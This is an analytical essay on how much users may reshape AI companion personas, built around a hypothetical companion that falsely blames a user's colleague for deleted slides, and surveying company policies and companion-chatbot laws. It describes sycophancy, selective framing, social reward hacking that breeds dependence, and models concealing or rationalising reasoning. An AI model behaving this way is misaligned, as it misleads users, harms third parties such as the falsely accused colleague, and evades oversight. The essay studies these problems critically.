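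In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity, and says it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue. The promise about system messages covers ChatGPT, but not a companion app that another company builds on the same model.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement. It separates a few hard constraints, which no instruction can change, from defaults that operators and users can adjust. A user can ask for profanity or harsh feedback. She can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when she talks about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. An operator can give Claude another name and personality, which Anthropic compares to an actor changing voice while keeping the same values. A persona therefore can't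 override Claude's principles, and Claude shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Anthropic describes honesty as close to a hard constraint, though it isn't one. Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind, and shouldn't create false impressions through selective framing. This is stricter than a ban on false statements because it would also rule out the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations that misled users by choosing which true facts to report.

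Anthropic applies this standard to sincere assertions, so a user can set up a role-play or request a one-sided essay without asking Claude to lie. It is hard to see how the exception for role-play could cover the companion's accusation against Tom, because Mara is using the reply as information to decide whether to report him. There is some room for argument, since "completely loyal" could set up a game in which the companion always takes her side, and the accusation would then be part of that game.

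In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models and opened it to public consultation. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

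Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft's draft code of conduct bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft places human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If Mara's trait conflicted with one of those rules, her companion should therefore follow the rule, even if that meant failing to be loyal.

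These rules are mainly about control, but they could affect a companion's character. Suppose a user asks for a devoted partner who begs her not to close the app. Whether that counts as resisting shutdown depends on whether we judge the character's words or the system's actions. The ban on hidden reasoning matters more for Mara. If her companion worked out that she had overwritten the slides but still blamed Tom, she or the company might find this in its reasoning. However, Williams and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can also reason its way to a convenient answer.

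Companion companies tend to leave more to the user. On Character.AI, users write the characters themselves, within content rules that forbid, among other things, promoting self-harm. In December 2024 the company said its notices remind users that a character isn't a real person and that they should treat what it says as fiction. Characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor" carry a further warning not to rely on them for professional advice.

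Treating everything a companion says as fiction avoids the conflict between persona and honesty, because a fictional character can't lie to its reader. The false accusation would then be acceptable as long as it broke no content rule, and Mara would be responsible for not believing it. This approach is reasonable for a vampire romance but works badly for a companion that someone consults about her job, since Tom is a real person and the complaint would go to a real manager.

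### The case for letting adults choose

Adults already choose partisan newspapers and friends who always take their side, without having to justify it. A woman going through a divorce might want an AI companion that takes her side for a few months. A developer that refuses to allow this needs a better reason than disagreeing with her choice.

The best argument for this position is that if users don't choose a companion's values, a company chooses them for millions of people who had no say. The company's defaults include judgements about which views deserve equal time and when a sad person needs a therapist. Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions showed that an owner's views can enter a chatbot's answers even without an instruction to consult them. OpenAI recognizes the general problem, writing that if its models obeyed instructions according to the company's own view of what is good for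 society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The usual reply is that a companion differs from a newspaper, which has a slant that a reader can learn and doesn't adjust it to her after a bad evening. Wanting an ally is also different from wanting false information. Mara never asked her companion to ignore evidence, and she might be furious to learn that it had. Tom didn't choose any of this, and Mara's freedom to take risks with her own beliefs doesn't entitle her to a companion that helps her endanger his job.

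Someone who favours free choice can accept all of this and still hold most of their position. The developer would require the companion to be accurate but let the user choose its political and moral outlook, as long as the companion made clear when it was arguing for one side. This arrangement is hard to fault for a single conversation. It is weaker over a year, because the companion can select true facts that suit the user's outlook, and a notice that it argues for one side may mean little to her months after she read it. She could switch to another companion, but the grief of Replika's users suggests that leaving one can be painful.

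### Why approval may be a poor guide

Other people agree that the user's interests should decide what she can change, but doubt that her choices in the moment reveal those interests. Users often prefer sycophantic replies, and they seemed to rate Claude lower mainly for harm they had noticed. If Mara gave a thumbs-up partly because she hadn't yet discovered the harm, her rating is weak evidence of what is good for her.

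The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues that many lonely or grieving users have no way to understand what they are talking to, and that long conversations can keep validating their views. This raises a concern about consent, because someone who doesn't know that a trait changes which facts she hears hasn't really agreed to that change.

This position can still treat users as adults. People often distinguish between what they want now and what they want on the whole, which is why someone might give a friend the car keys before a party. Anthropic applies a similar test to dependence on Claude, which it considers acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection.

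But somebody has to decide what Mara would want on reflection, and the obvious candidate is a company that knows her only through her messages and earns money from her. The company can easily claim that she would want candour, and she would find it hard to disprove. Anthropic lists paternalism and moralizing as forms of disrespect. The effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial were also small, and such limited evidence of harm to adults is a weak reason to override the wishes of every adult who wants some flattery.

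Mara could make part of the decision in advance by telling her companion, on a calm Sunday, to point out when the evidence is against her, even if she later orders it to stop. The company would then be enforcing her judgement, not its own. Carroll and colleagues' objection to freezing a person's initial preferences applies here too, because by next spring she may have good reasons to disagree with her earlier choice. A two-day delay before any change to the setting takes effect would help, because it would allow a lasting change of mind while usually preventing a change made in anger.

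### Personalization within limits set by society

In *Personalisation within Bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three levels of control over a model's behavior. National or international rules set limits for every model, each company can add its own restrictions, and users can personalize what remains. The benefits they list include autonomy and better representation of people poorly served by a single default. The risks include individuals becoming dependent and society becoming polarized.

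Polarization provides the best argument for this approach, because individual consent can't address it. If ten million people had companions that shared their politics, the two halves of the country could become less able to talk to each other, even if every user was satisfied and every companion was accurate. No user could prevent this by changing her own settings. A legislature can at least consider the problem, and voters can remove legislators but not a company's policy team.

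But whether society sets good limits depends on how it sets them. A government could use them to suppress companions that criticize it, and a majority could restrict personas that a minority values. The framework also still leaves companies to decide much of what lies between the legal minimum and the user's preferences, which today includes nearly all the rules on honesty and flattery for adults.

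The three levels work well for the easy parts of Mara's request. The law can stop the companion from helping her harass Tom, the company can require it to be accurate about the slides, and she can choose how warmly it breaks the news. The framework also identifies who should decide whether the companion may share all her political opinions, but it doesn't provide the answer.

### Judging the relationship over time

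Limits on individual replies can miss harm that builds up slowly. In *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) therefore judge a system by how it behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with its user, whose preferences change along the way. They describe tensions between well-being now and later, between being influenced and choosing freely, and between companionship with an AI and ties to other people. They call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to win short-term rewards in ways that harm the user's longer-term well-being.

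On this view, the same setting can be fine for one person and bad for another. If, after six months with a loyal companion, Mara has the confidence to talk to Tom directly and sees her friends as often as before, the loyalty has probably done her good. If she instead consults the companion before every meeting and has stopped calling her sister, it may have harmed her, even if every reply would pass a review. Lu and colleagues' case studies support this view, because no single reply marked Qwen's change from sympathetic to harmful.

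Putting the idea into practice is much harder. To judge Mara's relationship with her companion, a company would have to track her friendships, moods and opinions, which could intrude on her life more than the loyalty setting did. It would also need to know how she would have fared without the companion. People also disagree about what a good relationship is. A housebound man of eighty might reasonably prefer talking to a companion every day to occasional visits from neighbours he dislikes.

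A company can reduce the first two problems by evaluating settings instead of individual users. It could randomly offer volunteers different versions of "loyal", survey them after six months, and change the version that leaves people more isolated. This would not show whether Mara herself was worse off, but the company could let her judge that by asking her each month whether she is happy with how she uses the companion.

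All these positions allow Mara's companion a loyal tone, and none gives a good reason for it to misreport the version history. Accuracy is therefore the strongest candidate for a trait that users can't change, especially when a reply could affect someone outside the conversation. It is harder to decide whether Mara should be allowed a companion that shares her politics or becomes her main confidant, because the answer depends partly on long-term effects that nobody has measured and partly on how much weight to give an adult's own choice.

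### What the law regulates

Legislators have begun to regulate AI companions, but most of the rules that cover adult users concern disclosure and emergencies. The table shows the laws as of late 2026.

| Law | Disclosure and crisis response | Persona and flattery |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Notice that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; suicide protocol | No rule, apart from sexual content for minors |
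| California, SB 1119 (main duties from July 2027) | Notices and crisis protocol for minors | Flattery, simulated romance and emotional reliance, for minors |
| New York, Article 47 (in force November 2025) | Regular notices; suicide protocol | No rule |
| China, Interim Measures (in force July 2026) | Detection of distress; crisis intervention | Excessive catering to users and induced dependency |

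California's first law on companion chatbots, as reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines them as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts some bots, including those used only for customer service. A general assistant could meet this definition even if its maker never markets it as a friend.

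The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. These rules would not change what Mara's companion told her about Tom.

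New York's law is similar. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address a user's suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, with a referral to crisis services. RCBizJournal reports that operators must also remind users that they are talking to an AI at the start of a session and every three hours. New York legislators have since considered a bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, that would ban certain features for young users.

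California's second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, does apply to the persona. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

The statute, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires operators that admit users under 18 to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

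- using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- claiming to be sentient, human or capable of emotion

Push notifications and memory across conversations must be off by default. Sessions end after an hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. The memory rule restricts one of the main ways a companion adapts to its user. In tests by Jain and colleagues, stored profiles made several models more sycophantic. Operators must also assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot or an update that materially changes it. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably require this assessment.

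If Mara were 16, the law would still only partly cover her case. Telling her that she is the most talented person in her office could count as disproportionate flattery. The flattery rule probably wouldn't apply to the claim that Tom deleted her slides, which researchers would call sycophantic but which isn't praise. The law also requires only reasonable measures, so a single bad reply wouldn't prove a violation.

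The law could affect adults indirectly. An operator must either determine users' ages using the statute's methods or apply the children's protections to everyone. If the operator of Mara's app chose not to check ages, it would have to limit flattery and simulated romance for her too, whatever she preferred.

China's rules go further because they also restrict how a companion behaves towards adults. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. As translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. IAPP's *China’s regulation on AI companions takes force* lists work assistants and tools for education or research among the exemptions, so a service's purpose matters more than it does in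 California.

In China, providers must not excessively cater to users or induce dependency, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They must also detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and curb addictive use. They also face safety assessments and stronger duties towards minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

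A rule against excessive catering comes closer than any American law to covering the reply Mara received, but "excessive" gives the regulator wide discretion. It could describe a companion that endorses a false accusation or one that is too sympathetic about an unpopular opinion. The measures' stated purposes include national security and the public interest as well as the rights of individuals, so a Chinese user who wanted a companion to share her criticism of the government would have reason to worry about who decides how much agreement is excessive.
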